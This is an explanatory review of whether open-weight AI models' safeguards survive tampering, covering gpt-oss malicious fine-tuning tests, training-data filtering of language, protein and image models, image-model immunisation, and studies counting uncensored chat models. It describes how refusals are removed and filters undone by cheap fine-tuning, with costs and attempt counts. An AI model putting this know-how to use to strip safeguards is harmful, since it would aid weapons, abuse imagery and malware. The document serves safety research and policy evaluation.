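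For hacking, the team used competition exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. Training on 264 of them produced at most a slight improvement on professional-level exercises, and gpt-oss remained behind o3. Without hints, no model completed any of five longer simulated attacks on a network. Removing refusals could help little, since gpt-oss had not been refusing these exercises before the retraining. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. AI systems have since become far better at such tasks, so this result is weak evidence about newer open-weight models.

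### How the results entered the release decision

One question OpenAI asked before releasing gpt-oss was whether an attacker could retrain it to reach "High" capability, the level at which the company's rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model fell short of High in both biology and hacking. The comparison with o3 supported this conclusion, because OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. But the margin in biology may have been small, since in July the company had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High.

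OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It compared the retrained gpt-oss with three Chinese models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. Gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. OpenAI had not retrained the other models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

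OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out during the testing, and OpenAI relied on them for its conclusion. The same model would have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such small steps can add up, and they recommend judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

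OpenAI also let outsiders examine its methods before the release. SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting based on unpublished procedures, which the model could not have memorised.

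### Did filtering change gpt-oss?

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the biology cuts had an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals as well, to make the comparison fair. gpt-oss did not lag behind o4-mini in biology, so the team concluded that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that success may depend on the details of how a developer filters the data.

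This test is rather different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset leaves the subject in, and a large model may learn a fact well from the remaining half. The comparison also tests only the halving. If o4-mini's data had gone through the same weapons filter, which OpenAI had made for an earlier model, the similar scores can't be used to judge whether that filter worked. The result is therefore good evidence that thinning out a subject is ineffective, but only weak evidence that removing it would be.

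Web access would also have hidden some of the effect of a successful filter in the malicious fine-tuning test, since a model can look up what it never learned. OpenAI did not try training the model on the documents that the filter had removed, which is the attack most relevant to filtering. Wallace and colleagues say that this might have made the model more capable. *Deep Ignorance* tested a similar attack, but on a far weaker model. Training a version of gpt-oss on completely unfiltered data would have shown how much the filter affected the model, but the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train, over 130 times as much as one of EleutherAI's models.

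### What other developers report

Developers are hard to compare because few publish how much data they removed or how they checked the result. Casper and colleagues surveyed ten language-model families from the organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025. The survey covers releases up to October 2025.

| Model | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Testing under tampering |
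|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A whole section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
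| LLaDA | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Even the third column somewhat overstates the developers' work, because some of these passages describe safety examples added late in training rather than the removal of material from pretraining data. None of the ten reports mentions training a model specifically to resist tampering. The researchers also checked six image and video models that people have used for deepfakes. Only the reports for Flux and for Alibaba's video model Wan mention choosing data for safety, in a few sentences each, and none mentions testing under tampering.

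OpenAI's paragraph describes a filter whose effect is uncertain, so the length of a passage does not show how well a filter works. Since the survey, Black Forest Labs has documented its FLUX.2 image models much more fully, though outside tests of the models did not cover fine-tuning.

### Whole domains, attitudes and narrow topics

Several other teams had filtered language-model training data before *Deep Ignorance*, with less success. Two of them removed toxic or otherwise harmful text and then gave the models ordinary safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models that had seen the harmful text. Both teams suspected that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

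O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these findings by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of its sources. Rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request doesn't require any particular fact. A model can form an insult from ordinary words and common knowledge of people, and a few examples are enough to encourage it to do so. Bengio and colleagues similarly see filtering as more promising against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text.

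Casper and colleagues also list narrow scientific topics among the cases where filtering does not last. They cite *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), which tested a model that works with DNA sequences instead of text. The model's developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and the model's internal processing held useful information about those viruses even before fine-tuning. A narrow filter leaves closely related material in the data, and the model can learn much of the missing topic from it.

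The later study by Maiwald and colleagues suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They trained protein models with up to three billion parameters on data from which they had removed all viral proteins and, in one version, close relatives of those proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, so even broad filtering did not give lasting protection. One possible reason is that biological databases already hold the removed proteins in a clean, uniform format, whereas knowledge about making weapons is scattered across papers and laboratories.

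The distinction is also hard to apply when the dangerous and useful parts of a subject overlap. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking and defending computer systems, which require much of the same knowledge. Bengio and colleagues make a related point about commercial pressure, since programming is among the most valuable abilities a model can offer. Sexual imagery is also hard to classify, because a model must learn what bodies look like but needs no rare technical facts. In December 2025, researchers tested filtering on image models.

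### The price of undoing a filter

Casper and colleagues object to the whole approach because even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about ten hours on a single high-end processor, or roughly $50 at late-2026 prices. They assume that the 17 hours on two processors that O'Brien and colleagues report covered all four of their attacks. If each attack took that long, it would cost about $170, which is still cheap. The attack used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

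O'Brien and colleagues accept much of this. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and skill to run several thousand, so a defence that lasts ten times as long as others does not make an attack ten times as difficult in practice. Filtering withstands more fine-tuning than circuit breaking does, but still less than even a poorly funded attacker can afford. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether filtering "works" arises because some people compare it with other defences and others compare it with an attacker's budget.

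O'Brien and colleagues reply that finding suitable training data may be the difficult part. The WMDP-Bio datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that material is fairly harmless. They think that a good collection of relevant texts could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. As a precaution, they withheld the documents that their own filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues likewise assume, in their $50 estimate, that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

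This reply is reasonable, but none of these studies measured how good an attacker's data has to be. The $200,000 also paid for test questions and for a careful collection that other researchers could rely on. An attacker might manage with much rougher data that cost less to produce, which would make the obstacle smaller. The protection is also strongest in subjects where the missing knowledge is rare and takes an expert to recognise, and weakest where anyone can download thousands of examples.

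## December 2025: Testing whether filtered image models can be retrained

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) tested whether removing photographs of children from an image model's training data stops the model from being useful for making child sexual abuse material. Child-safety organisations had recommended this for any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google had pledged to follow their recommendations, but nobody had checked whether it worked. The paper concluded that current filters give closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. Ordinary photographs of children are easy to find, so anyone who wants to teach a filtered model what children look like has plenty of material.

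### Filtering one half of a combined concept

An image model may combine what it has learned separately about children and about adult sexual content, so a developer has to remove at least one of the two from the training data. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the data for Stable Diffusion 2. Creţu and colleagues removed images of children instead, because "child" is narrower and easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers anyone under 18, in photographs or in art, even if the picture shows only part of the body. They included art because a model might learn a child's shape from a sculpture and the look of skin from photographs.

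A developer could go further and remove all images of people from the training data. Researchers had already built an image model that way and could not get it to draw anyone, but few users would want a model that can't draw people.

Testing the filter on CSAM itself would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. As with CSAM, the model has to combine two concepts, one of which the filter has removed. Glasses also change how a face looks and can affect whether a viewer thinks the person is a child, which the researchers saw as a parallel with nudity.

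### Counting attempts

The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts someone needs to get the picture they want. Let *r* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The number of attempts needed is the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ α,

where α is a chosen probability, in this study 95%.

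If half of all attempts succeed, four attempts give a 93.75% chance of at least one success, just short of 95%, and five give 96.9%, so *n* is 5. If one attempt in ten succeeds, *n* is 29. A filter would have to reduce the success rate, *r*, to about 0.3% before someone needed a thousand attempts, and each attempt takes seconds on a suitable computer.

With an open-weight model, people can also raise *r* by fine-tuning. The total time is then

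*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *n*,

where *t*₁ is the time spent modifying the model and *t*₂ is the time to make and check one picture. Creţu and colleagues argue that a safe open-weight model would need a very large *t*₁, comparable to training a new model from scratch. Existing methods of fine-tuning take less than an hour.

### What the detectors missed

To filter out pictures of children, the researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting them from images, captions or both. The best method caught 93.9% of the child images in a hand-labelled sample from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, but it also flagged 35% of the adult-only pictures. On LAION-Face, a larger collection in which every picture contains a face, another method caught 92.4% of the child images, but running it on the whole collection would have cost too much. The researchers therefore used the CC3M method for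 both collections, and it caught 87.3% on LAION-Face.

This filter removed more than a quarter of each collection, although only about 7% of CC3M's images and 12% of LAION-Face's contain children. It still left an estimated 519,000 images of children in LAION-Face.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of each collection, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1 and keeping everything else the same. An attempt counted as a success if a human rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses.

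| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Child images caught by the filter | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left (estimated) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed, filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed, filtered model, automated search for prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
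| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23%, so the filter made the picture less likely but not rare. Creţu and colleagues attribute the lower numbers for LAION-Face to its size, and expect filtering to be even less effective for models trained on billions of pictures. But the detector also missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face, which may be part of the reason.

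The filter's clearest effect was on age. The children looked more than seven years older on average, and many were apparently teenagers. The count of attempts does not reflect this, because pictures of 16-year-olds and six-year-olds both count as successes. If only young children counted, the filtered models would need more attempts than the table shows.

Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection. Raters were still a little less confident about the resulting pictures than about those from the unfiltered models, and the children in them still looked about three years older.

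The researchers also fine-tuned models to depict three specific child actors. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models in how often the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or in how recognisable the child was. Only five raters, all from the team, judged these pictures, so they could have missed a small difference. But the result fits what happened with Flux, where people added the missing likeness themselves after the release.

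### A concept the model had never seen

A better detector would leave fewer images of children in the training data. To test whether a perfect detector would solve the problem, the researchers needed a model trained without any images of the concept. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a cartoon cat introduced in the Pokémon games in November 2022, after the model's release.

Prompts alone never produced the character, even when they described it in detail. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. The character's name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped the model. A repeat of the test with the letters scrambled produced 85 such pictures.

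The test shows that fine-tuning can add a new visual concept and that the model can then combine it with a familiar one. It is weaker evidence about children, because a cartoon character has one fixed design while children vary widely in appearance. However, a model trained without images of children would still have been trained on many images of adults, who resemble children at least as closely as ordinary cats resemble this character.

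### Playgrounds, mothers and picture quality

Filtering out pictures of children also removed whatever else those pictures showed. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing a playground, probably because most playground pictures in a collection of faces show children. The filtered CC3M model had no such trouble. Both filtered models could still draw mothers, but the mothers looked older, and the LAION-Face model more often drew women and mothers as paintings or in other artistic styles.

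A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but created others. With CC3M, it made the model worse at drawing playgrounds, which the original filter had not done. A standard measure of overall picture quality barely changed in most of the tests, so a developer relying on it could easily miss such distortions.

Filtering out more subjects does more damage to a model's performance on harmless requests. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed 11 categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters and children, which together made up about 38% of the pictures in another web collection. The success rate of requests for restricted subjects fell from 56.4% to 5.9%, but the model's score on a test of following harmless requests also fell, from 84.2 to 79.3.

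The study also tested keeping the restricted material and training a separate part of the model to handle it, so that the developer can remove that part before release. With it removed, 13.3% of restricted requests succeeded and the quality score was 82.3. If every request had these average chances, someone would need four attempts with the unfiltered model, 22 with the part removed and 50 with the filtered model. These numbers apply to the models before anyone fine-tunes them, so they are little help in judging an open release.

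### How far the results carry over

Creţu and colleagues studied models that are small by commercial standards. They argue that this makes their estimates of difficulty too high, if anything, because a larger dataset leaves more child images behind after filtering and a larger model combines concepts better. Their argument is reasonable if the detector stays the same. A rich company could pay people to check the images, although checking billions would be extremely expensive.

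The choice of stand-in matters more, because glasses are a small, common addition to a face. CSAM involves bodies and poses, which the test did not cover, and that combination may be much harder for a model to generate. The figure of 12 attempts therefore can't be used to estimate the number needed for real abuse images. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is more likely to carry over, though nobody can legally test this.

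It is also unclear how many attempts an offender would have to face before giving up. Creţu and colleagues point out that offenders are highly motivated, may share costs, and might accept days of computing if they consider it less risky than obtaining real abuse images. Twelve attempts is plainly too few to stop them, but requiring several thousand would not prove that a model was safe.

### Unskilled users

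Kamachee and colleagues cite this study and accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to make sexual images. They still think filtering sexual content substantially reduces abuse, because many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill. They compare filtering to measures against piracy. Determined people can always find pirated material, but according to one study they cite, removing links to it from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

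Creţu and colleagues mainly ask what a capable offender can do with a filtered model, while Kamachee and colleagues mainly ask how many people will make the effort. "No protection" is nearly accurate for capable offenders, since the only remaining effect was that the fine-tuned models drew somewhat older children, but filtering may still deter some people.

However, the experiments suggest that a filter has to be very good to stop unskilled users. When the filter had missed 6% to 13% of the children, someone who could only type prompts got the picture within about a dozen attempts. The same person could not have generated the cartoon character, which was absent from the model's training data. Better detection would therefore help most against people who can't fine-tune a model, but it would do little against those who can.

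The comparison with piracy is also weak because search engines can keep removing links as new ones appear, while a developer filters the data only once. After someone uploads a derivative with the missing content, the deterrent depends on how hard that derivative is to find. Neither paper measured how many people gave up. The low use of Stable Diffusion 2 for sexual images does not establish whether filtering deterred people, because the model was unpopular for other reasons too.

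### Image models built to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to permanently remove a concept from an image model after training. The simplest method, concept erasure, changes the weights so that the model no longer draws the concept when asked. However, *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning the model on apparently unrelated pictures could unintentionally restore erased concepts.

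Deliberate retraining is even more effective at restoring erased content. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style. After brief retraining, five produced the style in more than 80% of test pictures. The sixth, erased with a method called AdvUnlearn, produced it in only 27.5%, so erasure methods differ considerably in how well they withstand retraining.

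In a more ambitious approach called immunisation, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning works badly. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) combines two such adjustments. One increases the model's errors on harmful pictures, and the other pushes its internal processing of them towards random noise. Between these adjustments, the model trains on harmless pictures to preserve its other abilities.

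In the developers' own tests, GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style for about 600 steps of fine-tuning. After that, the model could roughly reproduce the paintings it had been shown but could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. According to Kamachee and colleagues, GIFT also resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. An older method, IMMA, blocked unwanted concepts more completely, but Abdalla and colleagues found that it badly damaged the model's pictures of other things. Abdalla and a GIFT co-author, Sarah Adel Bargal, also worked on the study by Creţu and colleagues, which contributed to the case against relying on filtering.

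An independent test of four other immunisation methods, including IMMA, gave discouraging results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, suspected that these methods mainly defend against the attack their developers had simulated. They fine-tuned each immunised model and its unprotected original in the same way, and measured how well each then performed the unwanted task. For image generators, this meant how closely the pictures resembled an artist's work. If *U* is that performance, the protection is

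100 × (*U*(original) − *U*(immunised)) / *U*(original).

Zero means no protection, and a negative number means that the immunised model learned the style better than the original did.

IMMA scored 18–24 for five artists against the expected attack. Its scores fell to between −2 and 13 when the attacker used different pictures and captions and altered the pictures slightly. Scores for CLAMP, a newer method, fell from 18–40 to 6–32, so some protection survived. The average score for a third method, which protects several styles at once, fell from 21 to −5 when one training setting was changed. Preparing for such changes in advance did not restore IMMA's protection.

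Li and colleagues did not test GIFT, and their tests on image generators covered only artists' styles, so the results don't directly show how well immunisation would keep out nudity. But they make it hard to trust a developer's claim that a model resists a certain number of fine-tuning steps, because the number may hold for only one kind of attack. Casper and colleagues suggest training such defences against more kinds of attack.

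### Why pictures may be easier to restore than technical knowledge

Filtered image models seem to regain removed abilities more easily than the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The evidence includes the work on children and the cartoon cat, as well as an experiment with art. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about nine million photographs after removing nearly all paintings and drawings. They then taught it the styles of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 works by each.

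When people compared the results with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a great deal of art, 76% thought the photograph-trained model matched the artist's style better. That comparison favored the photograph-trained model because Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. Against a stronger method built on Stable Diffusion, the photograph-trained model won only 31.5% of the time. Training on art first still helped, but the model could learn a style without it.

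One likely reason is that a missing visual concept overlaps heavily with what the model has already learned. A model trained without pictures of children has still learned about faces, hands, clothes and light from pictures of adults. It needs to learn different proportions, and every new picture shows many of them at once. Technical knowledge consists of more separate facts. Learning how one virus behaves doesn't give a model the correct temperature for a particular laboratory step, and a scientific paper may supply only a few of the facts a procedure requires.

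People can also judge a picture immediately. The formula for the number of attempts assumes that the user recognises a success, which is easy when the goal is a picture of a child wearing glasses. If a language model gives a novice 12 different answers to a technical question and one is correct, the novice may not be able to tell which. Repeated attempts therefore make up for a weak image model much better than for a language model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Small errors, such as a slightly wrong ear, also matter less in a picture than in technical instructions, where one wrong step can ruin an experiment.

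The third difference is the supply of training material, which may also explain why the filtered protein models were so easy to repair. Anyone can collect pictures of children or adult pornography and recognize what they show. In this respect, visual concepts are closer to toxic language than to knowledge of biological weapons. The supply of material may matter more than the difference between pictures and words.

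No published experiment has compared these explanations directly, and the existing tests measure different things. *Deep Ignorance* used exam questions, whereas Creţu and colleagues asked people what they saw. They also filtered out images of children rather than sexual content, so their study doesn't show how much work it would take to retrain a model like Stable Diffusion 2 to make good pictures of naked adults.

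The raters only had to recognise the subject, but people who make sexual images also care about quality. Someone modifying a filtered model might therefore restore recognisable nudity quickly, but still need a project as large as the one Unstable Diffusion planned to produce a model that anyone would prefer to an existing unfiltered one.

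## 2023 to 2026: Chat models with their refusals removed

People began publishing uncensored versions of open chat models soon after the first ones appeared in 2023, and by 2026 there were thousands. Removing refusals takes few resources, and according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers could bypass the safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested. Unlike training-data filtering, refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. It is harder to establish who wants the refusals removed and what they do with the resulting models.

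### The makers' reasons

One of the first people to make these models was Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who released modified versions of Meta's Llama models. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI* quotes him from May 2023: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He thought a model should no more argue with its owner than a toaster should. He also complained that ChatGPT had a progressive American outlook, and wanted every religious and political group to have its own model. Even in 2023 the work was not purely a hobby, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant that paid for the computing on one project.

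Hartford told 404 Media that he did not oppose alignment, which is training a model to follow human values. He wanted the operator of each service to add it, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could make different choices. But operators would then be able to leave out the safeguard as easily as Stable Diffusion 1's output filter.

Critics worried about hate, lies and child sexual abuse material, according to the First Amendment Coalition's summary of a July 2023 New York Times article. Hartford had GPT-4 write a rebuttal of his case and then a defence of it, and published both. *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* objects that an extremist group could also use such a model. In the defence, GPT-4 replied that the law should punish misuse rather than restrict the tool. Punishing misuse works only if somebody notices it, which is difficult when the model runs offline on a private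 computer.

Fiction and role-play are a large part of the demand for uncensored models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the tags and descriptions of 11,598 models that they considered uncensored. They found 3,446 offered for sexual role-play and 2,369 for sexual storytelling, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity and 238 for hateful or insulting speech. The largest group, 5,056 models, was offered only for uncensored content in general. A model could fall into several groups, and compressed copies counted separately, so a popular role-play model could add dozens to the total. The paper calls every function it counted malicious, including medical advice. Many people would disagree, at least about medical questions and erotic fiction about adults.

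Security workers have a different complaint, because the requests they make at work look like attacks. In WYSU's republished NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an AI security executive says that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. A counter-terrorism researcher adds that police might use one to simulate an attack. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues that soldiers may need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. It introduces three sets of military questions, measures refusals on 31 public models, and describes an attempt to remove the refusals from a military one.

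### Political censorship and DeepSeek R1

In the best-known political case, the American AI search firm Perplexity modified DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. R1 is a Chinese model that rivalled much more expensive American ones at reasoning. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that on topics censored in China, the original model gave Communist Party messaging instead of addressing the question. eWeek quotes Perplexity's team as writing that it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's "bias and censorship".

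Perplexity named its derivative R1 1776 and tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human reviewers and other language models to judge whether it evaded questions. The model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the derivative matched the original in mathematics and reasoning, but it reports no test of whether the derivative still declined dangerous requests. Perplexity wanted different answers about politics, and a model can give those while still refusing to help with a weapon.

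Lin and colleagues nevertheless include R1 1776 among their uncensored models, where it ranks second by number of likes. A count of uncensored models can therefore include a model that a company modified to give straight answers about Chinese history, as well as a hobbyist's model for writing pornographic stories and a criminal's coding assistant.

### Three studies of uncensored models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise missing safeguards. Excluding image generators and other unrelated software, the search found 8,608 language-model repositories from 1,303 accounts. A repository is a page that holds the files for one model, or occasionally several. These repositories were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site in September 2025.

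Sokhansanj then tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and breaches of European or Chinese rules. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting partial help as compliance. Its yes-or-no verdicts matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of 300 sampled answers. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, in its earlier September 2025 preprint, gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs still quotes the 74.1%.

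The gap is too large to be an accident of the sample, but its exact size depends on which models Sokhansanj chose. Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models and took one from each family where possible, so the sample doesn't represent what people download most. Some of the 20 modified models were also made from originals outside the five unmodified ones. One of those five, a small model that DeepSeek had made from Alibaba's Qwen, complied with 39% of requests though nobody had uncensored it. The other four each complied with at most 18%.

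Lin and colleagues focused more on crime. They collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face and drew a graph linking each to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled some models by hand, then trained a neural network to classify the rest, partly by their connections. They assumed that a model fine-tuned from an uncensored parent on toxic data was probably uncensored too. This method identified the 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers also compared a smaller sample of derivatives with their originals, using 55 harmful questions. Among models deliberately modified to remove refusals, the share of questions answered rose from 13–21% to 68–78%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed unusually worded ones.

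They then looked for these models in use and confirmed that 52 web applications advertising uncensored services ran on them. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. They found 32 relevant listings on three criminal forums, some selling applications and others advising on how to build them. They also report that a paid role-play service with over 14,000 active users had hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse, and that some users tried to evade the service's efforts to remove these scenarios.

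The third study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security firm 10a Labs, traces models from the people who remove their refusals to the applications that use them. The firm searched for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates, 30% of which it rejected as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, along with some merges and datasets. The firm also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious.

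The 25% figure comes from GPT-5's classifications, and the firm acknowledges that nobody checked a sample of them by hand. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include much ordinary adult fiction. The firm classed the other 75% as ambiguous and reports no category for plainly harmless applications. Only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated malware generators.

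Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the code and documentation of 229 GitHub applications and found only 14 (6%) built for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. Most of the others were private chat programs with benign purposes. The two studies cover different periods, and 10a Labs found many more applications, but the difference between this 6% and 10a Labs' 25% is probably due largely to what each study counted as malicious.

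### Why the counts differ

In May 2026, NPR reported in a story carried by WYSU that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| What counts | Any language model without effective safeguards | Any language model whose page matches certain words | Models that someone has deliberately uncensored | Models listed as abliterated |
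| Compressed copies | Included (about 75%) | Included | Counted separately | Not stated |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Over 6,000 |

Compressed copies make the biggest difference to the totals. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total falls from 11,598 to 2,951. Adding 10a Labs' originals to its copies gives 11,635, almost the same as Lin and colleagues' full total. The match is mostly a coincidence, because 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024 and kept collecting for eight months after Lin and colleagues stopped.

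The definitions also differ. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards to remove, such as early research models from before refusal training was common and a popular base model from the French company Mistral. Sokhansanj's search words include "roleplay", so the 8,608 may contain some models that their makers adapted for storytelling without removing the refusals. NPR counted only models whose uploaders had named one particular removal method.

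The counts of 8,000 and 3,000 can therefore both be correct. 10a Labs' count of 3,471 is the closest to the number of times somebody has removed a model's refusals, though 61% of the makers published only one model and some of the models may barely work. People can find and download several times that many files. All of these counts miss private collections and most other hosting sites.

### Automation, copying and supply

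Removing refusals took some technical knowledge until a program released in autumn 2025 automated the work. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month over the 22 months before the program appeared and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Sokhansanj had seen growth slow by the summer of 2025, so the increase was probably not just the continuation of an older trend.

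The program's direct share was large but not the whole increase. In November 2025, its first month, it accounted for 132 originals, or 55.5% of the total. That leaves about 106 made in other ways, a little above the earlier average, so at first it added to the older methods without replacing them. In early 2026 its share was 54%. If total output was about 338 a month, other methods were producing

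338 × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 155

originals a month, well above the earlier 89. Some of these may be the program's work too, because a fifth of all originals carried no sign of how their makers had produced them. New base models could account for others.

Other people had made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, mostly so that it would run on a home computer. One maker's 192 originals accounted for about 1,800 of the copies, and without that maker the average is about 1.9. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and one of them took requests from users. Because the copies are in other people's accounts, a model can remain available after its maker's account is gone.

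Companies also use the network of developers and volunteers who make uncensored models. 10a Labs describes one AI company that commissioned an uncensored model from an established maker and sold access to it. Volunteers made 73 further versions of the model for people to run themselves.

### Installation and use

New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated program arrived, so a surge in new models cannot have started it. 10a Labs points instead to software that lets people download and run a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the main program of this kind, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One model family, which that program offers by default, powers 30% of the applications.

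This is decent evidence that thousands of obscure uncensored models matter less than the few that are easy to install. An application developer needs only one model that works, so once someone has made one and packaged it conveniently, the next hundred add little unless they are clearly better.

The timing is weaker evidence that easier installation caused the growth, because AI coding assistants were also improving quickly in 2025, which made applications of every kind easier to write. To rule this out, 10a Labs would have needed to count similar applications built on ordinary open-weight models. If those grew just as fast, the trend had little to do with removing refusals. The data also end about four months after the automated program came out, too soon to tell whether the larger supply later led to more use.

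### Which models people modify

People who remove refusals seem to choose models for mostly the same reasons as everyone else. In early 2024, Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of the new uncensored repositories that 10a Labs found. By the second quarter of 2025 their share was 55%, and since then it has stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these Chinese models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, which 10a Labs thinks makers chose because it was widely used, not because it was Chinese. Individual makers' preferences vary a lot, but 41% of all entries have between three and eight billion parameters, a size that suits a laptop or gaming computer.

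Sokhansanj found a similar shift. Qwen's share of uncensored models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and that of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. New uncensored models tended to appear in clusters after major base-model releases.

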